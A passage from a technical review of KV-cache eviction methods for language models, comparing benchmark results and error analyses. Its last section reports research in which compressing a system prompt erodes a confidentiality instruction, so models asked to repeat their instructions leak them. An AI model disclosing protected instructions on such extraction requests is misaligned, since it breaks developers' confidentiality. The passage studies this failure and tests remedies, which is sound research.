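so it can draw as much attention as the entries it replaces. In the example, one average of the 1,000 entries would get a weight of 0.30 and a value of 0.2, which restores the output of 0.76 exactly. With real entries the result is approximate, because a query matches some keys in a cluster better than others.

Attention is divided among the averages and the kept entries, so one calculation gives both ρ and o_E. Gu and colleagues also tried storing the evicted content in a separate memory and adding its output after attention. They measured the cosine similarity between each method's reconstruction of o_E and the true vector, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. The averages scored 0.85 to 0.96 in most layers, while the separate memories scored between −0.09 and 0.44 and barely improved when enlarged.

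The gains in accuracy were smaller. The 64 averages count toward the budget, so each row of the table compares caches of equal size.

| Model and test | Entries per head | Without averages | With averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH500 | 512 | 48.00 | 52.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, RULER at 8,000 tokens | 2,048 | 76.65 | 77.15 |

Gu and colleagues suggest that averages preserve information that builds up over a long solution, whereas a needle test depends on one particular entry. The table is weak evidence for this because the two rows use different models, and the RULER score averages 13 tasks, not all of which are needle tests. The four-point difference on MATH500 is only about 20 problems. Gu and colleagues did not use the averages in their main mathematics experiments.

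The arithmetic of averaging supports the explanation better. Suppose one of 1,000 clustered entries holds an access code, and a later query asks for it. Let q·k / √d be 10 for that entry and 0 for the rest. The exponential of 10 is about 22,000, so the entry would receive 96 percent of the cluster's attention. For the average key, q·k̄ / √d is only 0.01. Counted 1,000 times, the average key adds about 1,010 to the softmax denominator, compared with 23,000 for the original entries, and the code makes up only a thousandth of the averaged value. Averaging thus loses both the code and most of the match that would have drawn attention to it. It loses much less when a step takes a little from each of many earlier tokens.

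### ResKV and the difference between two needle tests

*ResKV* (Zhan, Chen and Shang, 2026) adds the same kind of average to existing eviction methods. For each key-value head, it sets aside up to a fifth of the budget for averages, choosing the share that best reproduces the full output on a few queries from the prompt. It uses no averages where they bring no clear improvement. During decoding, a gate reduces the averages' weight whenever one kept entry receives much of the attention, because a diffuse average could then weaken a correct match.

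They tested two models with 10 to 40 percent of the cache, using SnapKV and Ada-KV as the underlying methods. The averages improved 63 of 64 results on RULER and all 32 on LongBench, with mean gains of 3.38 and 1.02 points. On RULER, the gain was 4.54 points when compression came before the question and 2.22 points when it came after. These gains exceed the half-point gain that Gu and colleagues found, perhaps because the underlying methods had lost more information that an average could restore.

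One model's scores on separate tasks show more clearly what averages preserve. The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-7B when SnapKV compresses the cache to 10 percent before the model receives the question.

| RULER task | SnapKV | SnapKV with averages |
|---|---|---|
| Find the most frequent words | 57.07 | 68.80 |
| Answer questions about passages | 20.80 | 24.00 |
| Find a needle in repeated filler | 19.20 | 43.20 |
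| Find a needle in ordinary prose | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Word frequencies depend on many entries, so the arithmetic predicts a gain there. The larger gain on the first needle task can also fit the arithmetic, because a cluster containing a single entry is an exact copy of that entry. The repeated sentences in that task have similar keys, so a few clusters may cover nearly all the filler and leave the needle in a small cluster of its own. Ordinary prose is more varied, so the needle's entries are more likely to share a cluster with unrelated ones.

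In these tests, a cache with some averages and fewer exact entries worked better than one with exact entries alone. The low-attention remainder therefore contributed something as a group, though not necessarily through its content. An average also takes up attention that would otherwise go to the kept entries, much as an attention sink does. Setting the averages' values to zero but keeping their keys would show how much of the gain comes from this shift in attention.

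### Higher scores after learned eviction

Bui and colleagues dispute the error formula's assumption that the full cache's output, o, is ideal. They use the term "attention dilution" for irrelevant tokens drawing attention away from relevant ones. If the dilution is severe, the model may perform better with o_S than with o.

Suppose there are m relevant tokens and n irrelevant ones, and that q·k / √d for each irrelevant token is at most Δ below the highest value among the relevant ones. Bui and colleagues prove that the irrelevant tokens' share of the attention is at least

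r / (1 + r), where r = (n / m) × exp(−Δ)

With one relevant token, 1,000 irrelevant ones and Δ = 5, r is 6.7 and the irrelevant tokens receive at least 87 percent of the head's attention. The relevant token may have 148 times the weight of any other token and still receive only 13 percent.

Their method adds small networks, called retention gates, to a model whose weights stay fixed. When an entry joins the cache, a gate assigns it a number β between 0 and 1, and its predicted usefulness after t steps is βᵗ. After 1,000 steps, this is still 0.37 if β = 0.999, but practically zero if β = 0.99. All gates share the same last layer, which makes scores comparable across the model. The method can therefore rank the entries of all layers and heads in a single list and keep the highest-scoring ones, so some heads keep far more entries than others.

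Bui and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model that accepts images and video. The table shows results for four of their seven tests. The last column gives the average across all seven as a percentage of the full-cache score.

| Average entries per head | MathVision (mathematics with figures) | MMMU-Pro (questions shown as images) | Video-MMMU (comprehension) | VideoMME (general video) | All seven |
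|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 48.68 | 40.64 | 55.00 | 54.22 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 52.63 | 41.10 | 59.33 | 54.93 | 103.3 |
| 512 | 51.97 | 43.87 | 61.33 | 54.41 | 103.7 |
| 256 | 51.64 | 41.85 | 57.00 | 54.15 | 101.5 |
| 128 | 47.04 | 40.41 | 57.00 | 54.85 | 98.3 |
| 64 | 33.88 | 32.49 | 42.67 | 54.15 | 81.4 |

The largest gain came on MMDU, a test of long conversations about images, with a smaller model of the same family. Gemini 3 graded the answers, and the overall grade was 3.57 with the full cache, 4.09 with 512 entries per head and 3.72 with 128.

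If dilution explains these gains, the evicted tokens had been making the full-cache model's output worse, which means the model was causally using them in this report's sense. A higher score after eviction is therefore poor evidence that the model was not using those tokens.

### Dilution or training

The gates had training that the full-cache model did not. Bui and colleagues trained them to match the full cache's predictions and also to predict the correct next token. The second objective rewards a gate for improving on the full cache. For MMDU, they trained the gates on MMDU-45K, a dataset of the same kind of conversation. The gates may therefore have worked partly as light fine-tuning, for example by shifting the model towards a style of answer that the grader scored higher.

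On MathVision, the trained method beat the full cache when its gates shared a last layer, but not when each gate had its own. With 512 entries per head, it scored 51.67 with the shared layer and 44.74 with separate layers, compared with 48.68 for the full cache. The choice of entries evidently matters, but these scores do not show that the better choice works by reducing dilution.

Gu and colleagues' gates allow a comparison without the reward for correct answers, because they were trained only to reproduce the full-cache model's predictions on general long documents. With half of the cache, Qwen3-8B scored 47.53 on LongBench and 93.79 on RULER, compared with 47.39 and 93.86 with the full cache, so removing thousands of entries brought almost no gain. The comparison is imperfect because the tests contain only text, and because training a gate to imitate the full cache does little to make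 it outperform the full cache.

In an earlier trial, Gu and colleagues trained gates for Qwen3-0.6B on next-token prediction and allowed them to keep every entry. If irrelevant tokens did much harm, the gates should have learned to suppress them. Instead, they gave all entries nearly the same value, which leaves attention unchanged, and evicting entries by those values reduced the RULER score from 70.01 to 4.33. This is evidence against strong dilution in ordinary text, though the trial lasted only 100 training steps and most next tokens are predictable without distant context.

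Eviction can also raise scores above the full cache's without training. On MATH500, Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B solved 83.2 percent of problems with the full cache and 86.9 percent under random eviction with 1,024 entries per head. Random eviction does not separate relevant from irrelevant working. The average solution also grew from 5,258 to 7,342 tokens, and the extra working may have helped. On AIME 2025, random eviction scored only 38.8 percent with twice as many entries per head, compared with 70.0 percent for the full cache. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that random eviction lowered Qwen3-4B's score on MATH500.

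The best evidence for dilution in Bui and colleagues' paper comes from needle tests with 64,000 tokens of text, where a model with learned eviction again had the highest accuracy. A grader's preferences cannot explain that result. Training the full-cache model a comparable amount on the same data would help show whether removing distractors explains it.

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues also suggest that mild compression may bring out useful routes through the attention heads. However, they describe accuracy at moderate compression as largely intact rather than improved. Their passages are also short, so dilution should have had less effect than in a text of 64,000 tokens.

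### Why a deterministic rule cannot measure its own error

After eviction, a system can still calculate o_S, but it has deleted the values it would need to calculate o_E. *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves that this loss cannot be repaired if the eviction rule is deterministic and chooses entries without using their values. H2O and SnapKV are rules of this kind.

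The proof compares two caches that are identical except that the second has the same vector w added to every evicted value. The eviction rule ignores values, so it evicts the same entries from both caches, and the remaining entries are identical. Any estimate based on those entries must therefore be the same for both caches, but their full outputs differ by ρw, and w can be arbitrarily large. In the example with 1,000 small weights, the same kept entries give an error of 0.24 if the evicted values average 0.2, and 2.70 if they average 10.

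Taking the sizes of values into account does not solve the problem, because rotating an evicted value changes its direction but not its size. Storing the average of the evicted values would reveal the change used in the proof, but it would miss changes that cancel out in the plain average and not in the attention-weighted one.

Xie and Alanwar demonstrated the problem in Qwen2.5-1.5B by shuffling the evicted values among the evicted entries. Over six shuffles, the relative error ranged from 0.014 to 0.898, although the reduced cache stayed the same. Shuffling attaches real values to the wrong keys, so the model would not produce these caches from text. The theorem likewise covers all possible caches, so it does not rule out a signal that is often right in practice. In one of Xie and Alanwar's tests, the evicted entries' share of the total score gave some information about failures. For H2O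 and SnapKV, this share was higher in a failure than in a success about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

### Estimating the error from a random sample

Xie and Alanwar solve this by evicting part of the cache at random, with known probabilities. Their method always keeps the highest-scoring entries, the first four tokens and the 32 most recent ones. It keeps each remaining entry i with a probability πᵢ that rises with the entry's score, and stores that probability. When the head later uses a sampled entry, it multiplies the entry's term in the attention formula by 1/πᵢ, so an entry that had a one-in-ten chance of being kept counts as ten entries.

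The sample also allows an estimate of its own error, for the same reason that an opinion poll can have a margin of error. Write aᵢ for exp(q·kᵢ / √d), ŷ for the corrected output and N for the corrected denominator. The estimated variance is

V = (1 / N²) Σᵢ (1 − πᵢ) / πᵢ² × aᵢ² × ‖vᵢ − ŷ‖²

where the sum runs over the sampled entries that remain. Each term requires only a stored key, value and probability. In the running example, let all 1,000 small entries have a value of 0.2 and a one-in-ten chance of staying. About 100 remain, and the square root of V is about 0.016. Deleting all 1,000 would have caused an error of 0.24, with nothing left in the cache to reveal it.

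Xie and Alanwar use this variance to calculate an upper estimate of the error, intended to hold at least 90 percent of the time. It held in about 97 percent of 12,096 combinations of layer, head and query. The estimate is loose. When a quarter of the cache remained, the median estimate was about three times the median actual error. But it ranked cases well, with a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 between estimated and actual errors.

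At that budget, the sample also reproduced the full output better than keeping only the top-scoring entries, with a median relative error of 0.032 versus 0.045. Shi and Gu found that the entries with the largest weights are nearly the best ones to keep, but they did not allow a kept entry to represent others, so the two results are compatible.

Even so, when the cache was compressed before the question was asked, neither H2O nor the sampling method retrieved any passcodes at the budgets tested. The error estimate helped when the system could recover evicted entries. In 30-turn conversations with a tenth of the cache, a system that recovered entries when the estimated error was high answered 97 percent of questions about earlier facts, compared with 9 percent for a system that kept only the top-scoring entries.

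The estimate of eviction error is a poor general predictor of wrong answers. On LongBench, it ranked failures above successes only 56 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 73 to 80 percent for the model's confidence in its output. Most of those failures also occurred with the full cache, so eviction had not caused them. The estimate was better at identifying the failures that eviction had caused, doing so in 65 to 75 percent of comparisons, compared with 47 to 54 percent for the model's confidence.

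## Long-range retrieval: where average scores mislead

Most claims that a model needs only a small share of its cache rest on an average over many benchmark tasks. That average can stay high even when the model fails almost every task of one kind, usually the kind that requires an exact detail from far back in the text. How misleading the average is depends on the tasks, the scoring and what the researchers count as the budget.

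### What LongBench, RULER and needle tests ask

LongBench consists mostly of existing datasets with long documents. Feng and colleagues divide its 16 datasets into six kinds of task: questions about one document, questions about several documents, summarization, learning from examples in the prompt, code completion, and a few artificial tasks. According to *LaCache* (2025), texts in most of the datasets average between 5,000 and 15,000 tokens. For most tasks, the score measures how much the model's wording overlaps with a reference answer, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit.

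RULER's texts are synthetic, so researchers can choose their length. Eight of its 13 tasks are variants of the needle test. The text may contain one needle, decoys with other labels, or several values under one label, and the model may have to retrieve several needles at once. In the other tasks, the model must follow chains of variables, find the most frequent words, or answer questions about passages.

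As the cache shrinks, LongBench averages fall much more slowly than RULER averages. In *DropKV* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 49.91 on LongBench with the full cache and 45.51, or 91 percent of that, with 5 percent of the cache. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on RULER texts of about 4,000 tokens, where it scored 94.7 with the full cache. With SnapKV, it scored 76.2 with half of the cache and 54.9 with a tenth. The best of six methods scored 71.7 with a tenth of the cache, which is 76 percent of the full-cache score, even though it kept twice the share of the cache kept in the LongBench test. The two tests used different models and methods, but Go and Park found the same contrast with a single model and method.

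### Why LongBench averages fall slowly

Some LongBench results involve little eviction. *KeyDiff* (2025) reports that 51 percent of the prompts are longer than 8,000 tokens. With a budget of 8,000 entries per head, nearly half of the prompts fit entirely in the cache, and the method removes an average of 23 percent of entries. With a budget of 6,000, it removes 33 percent.

The score also depends less on the middle of the text than one might expect. StreamingLLM evicts the middle, but in *SemantiCache* (2026) it still scored 27.88 on Llama-3-8B with 20 percent of the cache, which is 80 percent of the full-cache score of 34.88. SnapKV, which can keep tokens from anywhere in the text, scored slightly less, at 27.22. The middle mattered more on Mistral-7B, where StreamingLLM kept 67 percent of the full-cache score and SnapKV kept 87 percent.

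Scores vary widely between tasks. *Predicting Future Utility* (2026) reports scores for each dataset with 80 percent of the cache removed. The table shows some of these scores for one model, using a method that ranks cache entries by their keys.

| LongBench task | Full cache | 20 percent of the cache | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper (questions about research papers) | 45.93 | 26.76 | 58% |
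| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 63.00 | 55.98 | 89% |
| GovReport (summaries) | 32.43 | 28.38 | 88% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge, with passages) | 88.71 | 88.58 | 100% |
| Counting distinct passages | 11.50 | 11.00 | 96% |
| Finding the passage that a summary describes | 100.00 | 86.83 | 87% |
| Average of all 16 tasks | 48.51 | 42.32 | 87% |

The Qasper score falls by more than 40%, which the average doesn't show. The model may know many of the TriviaQA answers from its training, but confirming this would require a run without the passages. On the counting task, the model nearly always fails even with the full cache, so eviction can barely lower its score.

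Code completion may depend mainly on nearby lines. *CriticalKV* (2025) found that LongBench's code tasks are insensitive to eviction, and that scores with 20 percent of the cache can exceed those with the full cache. But this does not hold for every method. In *Predicting Future Utility*, the score on one of the two code tasks fell from 50.72 to 42.38 with 20 percent of the cache.

Low scores with the full cache are a wider problem. LongBench-v2, a harder successor, has four-option questions, so guessing would score about 25. Bui and colleagues found that Phi-3-mini scored 28.79 on it with the full cache, and between 26.13 and 31.44 with three eviction methods limited to 1,024 entries. When a model barely beats guessing with the full cache, its scores with a smaller one can't show how much of the text it needs.

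### Counting the answers that eviction breaks

A better measure counts the questions that the model answers correctly with the full cache but incorrectly with the compressed one. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *KVDiagnosis* for Qwen3-8B with eight compression methods. Most evict entries, but one removes components of the keys and one reduces numerical precision. They tested each method at up to three strengths, for a total of 23 settings. The table is calculated from their counts, averaged over all settings.

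| Test | Correct with full cache | Share of these answers lost | Resulting drop in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 8,000 tokens | 88.0% | 26.8% | 23.6 points |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | 86.5% | 24.7% | 21.3 points |
| HotpotQA | 74.0% | 24.3% | 18.0 points |
| Qasper | 29.5% | 24.1% | 7.1 points |

Compression turned about a quarter of the correct answers wrong on every test, but the score fell three times as much on RULER as on Qasper because Qasper had fewer correct answers to lose. Any answers that changed from wrong to right would shrink the drop in a published average further. At least part of LongBench's apparent robustness therefore comes from the model's low scores with the full cache, rather than from the model relying less on the text.

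Every RULER question that the model answered correctly with the full cache failed in at least one compression setting. Some settings were severe, such as storing each number with 2 bits, so this is only weak evidence about mild compression. Qiu and colleagues also found that methods with similar average scores can fail on different questions, so they may have kept different information.

A wrong answer after eviction does not prove that the information is gone. The supporting evidence in the cache was partly or mostly missing for 63.2 percent of the broken answers, but in other cases the model may have given too little attention to evidence that was still there. In 96 failures with low attention to the evidence, multiplying that attention by four repaired 29.2 percent. Boosting the same number of other entries repaired 6.3 percent.

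### Finding a string but failing to copy it

RULER's average has the same weakness as LongBench's, because eviction affects its 13 tasks very differently. *KVFetch* (Dong, 2026) gives separate task scores for Qwen2.5-7B on texts of about 16,000 tokens. The baseline is a version of SnapKV that keeps 20 percent of the cache and receives the question before evicting anything. The last column shows the scores with Dong's method, KVFetch, added to the baseline.

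| RULER task | Full cache | Baseline | KVFetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number in repeated filler | 99.2 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| One number in ordinary prose | 99.2 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| One long identifier in ordinary prose | 99.2 | 0.8 | 78.4 |
| Several needles requested at once | 99.2 | 80.0 | 96.0 |
| Several values under one label | 92.0 | 38.6 | 47.4 |
| One needle among many similar ones | 56.8 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
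| Chains of variables | 99.6 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| Average of all 13 tasks | 85.1 | 54.3 | 64.9 |

*What Matters for Aggressive Decoding-Time KV Eviction?* (2026) identifies tasks that require several scattered tokens at once as the hardest. The model found several needles in 80 percent of cases but a single long identifier in fewer than 1 percent, so the number of needles does not explain these results. The identifier is a UUID, a string of 32 hexadecimal digits and four hyphens, and the answer counts only if the whole string is right.

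To find out where the copying fails, Dong counted the correct tokens in each answer before the first mistake. The average was 31.25 with the full cache, 10.84 with the baseline and 5.43 with H2O. The model often found the right string and began to copy it, but then lacked the entries needed to continue. Dong calls this "sequential forgetting". Entries at the start of the string score highly because the question leads to them. Later digits have no connection with the question and score low, although the model will need each of them for one step.

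These counts also show how partial credit can hide failures to copy a whole string. If the test gave credit for the correctly copied part of each string, the baseline would score about 35 instead of 0.8. LongBench scores answers by overlap, which is closer to giving partial credit, and its tasks do not require long exact copies. KVFetch raised the LongBench average only from 39.67 to 39.99. With the same baseline and budget, the same model scored 100 on LongBench's passage-finding task, where the answer is only a passage number.

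Raising the baseline's budget to 40 percent of the cache hardly helped, as it copied only 3.2 percent of the identifiers correctly. KVFetch keeps a second store for rare tokens such as hexadecimal digits, with each number reduced to 4 bits. When the model's strongest attention moves forward through the text at least twice within eight steps, KVFetch treats this as copying and loads the next eight tokens from the store. These replace low-scoring entries, so the model reads the same number of entries as before. The whole system uses 20.36 percent of the full cache's memory, while a baseline with 22.9 percent scored only 1.6 on the identifier task.

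Dong concludes that existing methods fail because they look up entries by content and never by position. One of the paper's own experiments weakens this explanation. KVFetch copied 89.6 percent of the identifiers when it chose entries from the second store by their match with the current query, and 80.0 percent when it took the next tokens in order. Both versions still relied on movement through the text to detect copying. But looking up the digits by content worked well once they were available, so the more important change seems to be that KVFetch no longer deletes them.

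The paper also overstates how much of the damage sequential forgetting explains. It attributes 86 percent of the gap between the baseline and the full cache to this failure. That figure includes every point lost on nine tasks, some of which have many similar needles. On those tasks, Dong says the model picks the wrong needle rather than losing its place while copying. KVFetch closed about a third of the gap, and more than half of that gain came from the identifier task.

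### A passcode stated once

The question about the long identifier came before eviction, but during long reasoning, entries have to be evicted before it is clear which ones the model will need. Wang and colleagues tested this with a passcode that the text states once. The model has to give the passcode after 57 rounds of eviction, spanning more than 3,600 tokens. Unlike in their planted-fact experiment, each method selects which entries to keep.

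Two of the methods use scores that should treat a passcode very differently. R-KV subtracts a penalty for redundancy from SnapKV's score:

score = λ × SnapKV score − (1 − λ) × redundancy

The redundancy term grows with the average similarity between the entry's key and the other keys in the cache. Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives both terms the same weight. A restated fact has keys that resemble others, so R-KV tends to remove the extra copies. A passcode resembles nothing else in the text, so it receives little penalty.

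TriAttention records each head's typical query in advance and uses it to estimate how much attention a key would receive 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 65,536 steps ahead. It averages these estimates, which favours keys that typical queries will read. A question about a passcode is not typical, which may be why the method scores the passcode's entries too low.

The table compares the results with average accuracy on the reasoning tasks for Qwen3-4B, counting the two AIME competitions as one task. All methods keep the prompt in the reasoning tests. The third column converts the average log-probability of the correct passcode into odds.

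| Method | Passcode recovered | Typical probability of the passcode | Average on reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-KV | 83.6% | 1 in 2 | 57.0 |
| VaSE | 34.4% | 1 in 48 | 60.0 |
| TriAttention | 1.6% | 1 in 67,000 | 63.6 |
| SnapKV | 0.4% | 1 in 67,000 | 60.3 |
| Random eviction | 0.0% | 1 in 93 million | 63.9 |

The two rankings are almost reversed. R-KV is the best method for retrieving the passcode and the worst for reasoning. The reverse is true of random eviction, though it leads TriAttention by only 0.3 points on reasoning. Without the rule that protects the prompt, R-KV moves up only one place on the reasoning tasks, passing SnapKV.

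Random eviction fails because a given token is unlikely to survive it. With a budget of 1,024 entries, a given head has only a 3.2 percent chance of still holding a given token after 57 rounds. The planted-fact experiment showed that one head is rarely enough, and the chance that at least two of a layer's eight heads hold the token is about 2.5 percent. A passcode of several tokens is even less likely to survive.

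Wang and colleagues argue that such cases are rare in reasoning because the model keeps restating what it needs. The reasoning scores support this for the problems they tested, where the prompt states the essential facts and the eviction rule protects the prompt. Those scores do not support discarding tokens at random when important details arrive later. In Garcia's needle test, the model retrieved few of the facts between the protected ends of the text when tokens were evicted at random.

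### When the answer needs much of the text

A single-needle test is also extreme because the model needs only a tiny part of the text. *KV Cache Offloading for Context-Intensive Tasks* (Bocharnikov, Ermakov et al., 2026) sorts benchmarks by how many separate pieces of text an answer requires. It rates LongBench, RULER and the standard needle test as low, with fewer than three pieces on average, and counts ten or more as high.

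They tested offloading, a form of selection that stores the cache in the computer's slower main memory and loads a few entries onto the graphics processor at each step. Since offloading deletes nothing, a failure means the method did not load the right entries or stored them too coarsely.

The researchers built their own test, Text2JSON, from 500 texts of 10,000 to 63,500 tokens about products, medical professionals, organizations and films. The model must turn each text into a structured list of 3 to 20 records, each with several fields. The facts are artificial, so the model cannot know them from training. The score is the number of individual items the model gets right, divided by the number of distinct items in its answer and the reference combined. If the reference has ten items and the model gets nine right and one wrong, it scores 9/11, or 82 percent.

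The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The multiple-needle test uses texts of about 128,000 tokens. The last column shows results for a task in which the model converts web pages into tables.

| Method | Multiple needles | Text2JSON | Web pages to tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 98.91 | 91.25 | 50.50 |
| ShadowKV | 92.64 | 69.38 | 15.75 |
| ArkVale | 96.64 | 22.10 | 3.37 |
| LRQK | 98.64 | 87.99 | 8.75 |
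| YAKV | 98.45 | 90.83 | 33.37 |

All four offloading methods moved the same amount of data, less than 1 percent of the full cache per step. ArkVale lost only 2 points on the multiple-needle test but more than three-quarters of its score on Text2JSON, even though Text2JSON gives partial credit. Even a multiple-needle test is therefore a poor predictor of performance on tasks that draw on most of a document.

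Some of the drop in scores may come from broken formatting rather than missing facts. Bocharnikov and colleagues found that Llama models often got stuck and produced invalid structures. Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.75 on Text2JSON with the full cache and 3.30 with LRQK, a far larger relative drop than Qwen3-4B's.

Bocharnikov and colleagues also examined whether the model needed more cache entries or the methods selected the wrong ones. ShadowKV normally loads 1.56 percent of the tokens at each step. After they removed its lossy compression of the keys, it still had to load 5 to 10 percent to match the full cache. They then replaced its selection rule with an ideal one that computes the true match between the query and every key. The ideal rule needed considerably fewer entries, so much of the extra loading had been compensating for poor selection.

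ShadowKV and ArkVale choose entries in groups, using one summary for each group of neighbouring keys. The researchers' own method, YAKV, keeps a rough copy of every key, at 2 bits per number, and uses these copies to decide which entries to load. It came within half a point of the full cache on Text2JSON but lost a third of the score on converting web pages, although the researchers describe its accuracy as near-lossless.

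Even in a demanding task, the model may need only a small share of the cached entries at any one step. But its answer draws on the whole document, so a method would fail if it kept only the entries needed at one step and permanently evicted the rest.

### What a budget of 10 percent means

The budget can also mislead. Qiu and colleagues point out that a "50%" budget may mean half of the tokens in one method, fewer components per key in another and lower numerical precision in a third. Shi and Gu found a related problem among methods that all evict tokens. Of the 14 they examined in KVPress, the NVIDIA library behind many of the published comparisons, nine give every head the same number of entries, while the other five, including KVzip, let some heads keep more than others.

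KVPress stores all the heads of a layer in one block of memory, which requires them to have the same length. The five methods with uneven budgets therefore cannot delete entries. They instead mask the entries to exclude them from attention, so the whole cache stays in memory. The methods with equal budgets shrank the cache to between 0.09 and 3.6 percent of its full size.

Suppose a layer has eight heads and a text of 1,000 tokens, so that the full cache has 8,000 entries. One head keeps 660 entries and the other seven keep 20 each, for a total of 800. Several different figures describe this cache:

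| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Entries the layer can read | 10% |
| Tokens that at least one head can read | at least 66% |
| Memory in use if the library masks entries | 100% |
| Memory in use if every head gets as much space as the largest | 66% |

A strict limit of 10 percent per head would remove 560 of the first head's 660 entries. The other heads could each keep 80 more, but these might help little if the first head does most of the retrieval.

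Shi and Gu measured the effect of a strict per-head limit with their own method, ContourKV, which ranks entries by KVzip's score. Without the limit, all heads share one threshold, chosen so that they keep s entries on average, and a head can exceed s. This version used 3.5 to 84 percent of the full cache's memory. With the limit, every head keeps exactly s entries, using the same ranking. The limit lowered the benchmark score in 140 of 157 runs. The loss averaged 14.1 points on LongBench with s = 32 and reached 62.2 points on RULER with s = 128.

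The texts ranged from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, so a budget of 32 entries per head covers at most 0.8 percent of the text and 128 covers at most 3.1 percent. The loss would probably be smaller if half of the cache were kept, because a strict limit would then remove fewer important entries. Even with the strict limit, ContourKV beat the library's version of KVzip in 93 of 160 runs and lost in 22, while using 28 to 1,078 times less memory. A method with an equal budget is therefore not always worse than one with an uneven budget, if the methods also differ in other ways.

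The model cannot read a masked entry, so a good score under masking still shows that it could do without that entry. The score doesn't show that the method saves memory, which would require storage that allows the heads' caches to differ in length. It also doesn't show that every head could work with only the stated share of the cache.

To interpret a claim that 5 percent of the cache suffices, readers therefore need to know at least whether each head was limited to 5 percent and what share of the tokens at least one head could still read. In Go and Park's LongBench result with 1.5 percent of the cache, for example, a few heads kept most of the text. The result shows that most heads can do without most of the text, but the model as a whole may still read nearly all of it.

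## Prompts with several instructions: which ones eviction erases

RULER and LongBench mostly ask for one thing per text. Everyday prompts often combine several instructions, such as to answer in French, stay under 100 words and keep certain details private. Eviction can make a model ignore one of these while it still follows the others, so its answers may look normal. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2026) studied how unevenly eviction affects different instructions.

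### Some instructions fail sooner than others

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B answered the 541 prompts in IFEval, which contain instructions that a program can check. The instructions fall into nine classes, including language, length, keywords, punctuation and letter case. While the models answered, one of five methods (StreamingLLM, H2O, SnapKV, TOVA or KNorm) evicted up to 90 percent of the instructions' cache entries.

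Accuracy fell at different rates for different classes of instruction. With StreamingLLM and prompts that contained several instructions, Llama almost always used the requested language under mild eviction, but its accuracy on this class fell quickly as eviction increased. The differences between classes remained when Chen and colleagues divided each class's accuracy by its accuracy with the full cache.

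They also ranked the classes by accuracy with the full cache and again at each level of eviction, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the number of places class i has moved and n is the number of classes. If the best of nine classes drops to last place and the others keep their order, ρ falls from 1 to 0.4. In the experiment, the ranking broke down sooner for prompts with several instructions than for prompts with one. Chen and colleagues conclude that differences in difficulty between instructions cannot fully explain this. They suspect that eviction also removes more of some instructions than of others.

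The rank correlation is a crude measure of this. It stays at 1 even if classes decline at very different rates, as long as their order doesn't change, and it drops if two classes with nearly equal accuracy swap places. The comparison also uses different prompts for one instruction than for several. Chen and colleagues tested this more directly in a case study with two instructions, by counting which entries survive.

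### A confidentiality instruction that stops working

A system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation with a model. Because the same text serves many users, a provider can compress its cache once and reuse it. Developers often tell the model to keep the text private.

Chen and colleagues built system prompts from a confidentiality instruction followed by a task instruction from IFEval. They compressed only the system prompt, then either gave the model an ordinary request or asked it to repeat its instructions. They measured leakage as the share of the task instruction's words that appeared in the answer in the same order.

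With little eviction, the models leaked hardly anything. Leakage rose as eviction increased, very sharply with StreamingLLM. With most methods, the models still followed the task instruction nearly as well as before, so a test of the task alone would have missed the leakage. At the highest levels of eviction, leakage fell again, but only because the models had lost the text they were supposed to keep private.

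When the two instructions were reversed so that the task instruction came first, the models quickly got worse at following it. They usually followed the last instruction better, although reversing the order did not exactly reverse the results, and the pattern depended on the method and the model.

### Which entries survive

When the confidentiality instruction came first, most methods kept a much larger share of the task instruction's entries than of the confidentiality instruction's. StreamingLLM and SnapKV were the most uneven and leaked the most. When the order was reversed, the methods kept a larger share of the confidentiality instruction, but not as large as they had kept of the task instruction in the same position.

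StreamingLLM evicts more of the first instruction because it keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones. If each of two instructions has 80 tokens and the method must evict half of the 160, it keeps the first 4 tokens and the last 76, so 4 tokens of the first instruction survive, compared with 76 of the second.

Chen and colleagues offer tentative explanations for the other methods. SnapKV ranks entries by the attention they receive from the end of the prompt. Here the end belongs to the second instruction, which probably attends little to an unrelated first one. *Coverage-Driven KV Cache Eviction for Efficient and Improved Inference of LLM* (2026) reports the same bias in SnapKV across heads and layers. In its example, a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was the first option, SnapKV mostly kept the last few tokens of the prompt instead of that option.

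H2O's original running sum of attention favours early tokens, but the version in this test divides the sum by the number of later tokens. Tokens tend to attend to their neighbours, so an early token gets little attention from most of the text and its average is low. TOVA, by contrast, tended to keep the confidentiality instruction in either order, perhaps because the instruction's commanding wording draws attention.

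KNorm came closest to evicting equally from both instructions, yet the model still followed instructions poorly and leaked a lot. Equal eviction is therefore not enough if the method keeps the wrong entries.

All five methods also had to choose which entries to keep before the user's request arrived. A confidentiality instruction matters only when someone asks for the hidden text, and attention within the system prompt may not show that the instruction's entries will be crucial then. The same problem arose in Shi and Gu's needle tests when eviction came before the question.

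### Protecting tokens and dividing the budget evenly

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies that leave the total budget unchanged. The first protects a short phrase in the confidentiality instruction, which forbids disclosure and tells the model how to refuse. The second, which they call fair eviction, keeps the same share of each instruction. If instructions X and Y have n_X and n_Y tokens, the numbers kept, b_X and b_Y, must satisfy

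b_X / n_X = b_Y / n_Y

In the example with two 80-token instructions, the fair version of StreamingLLM keeps 41 tokens of the first and 39 of the second. (The small difference comes from the four attention sinks.)

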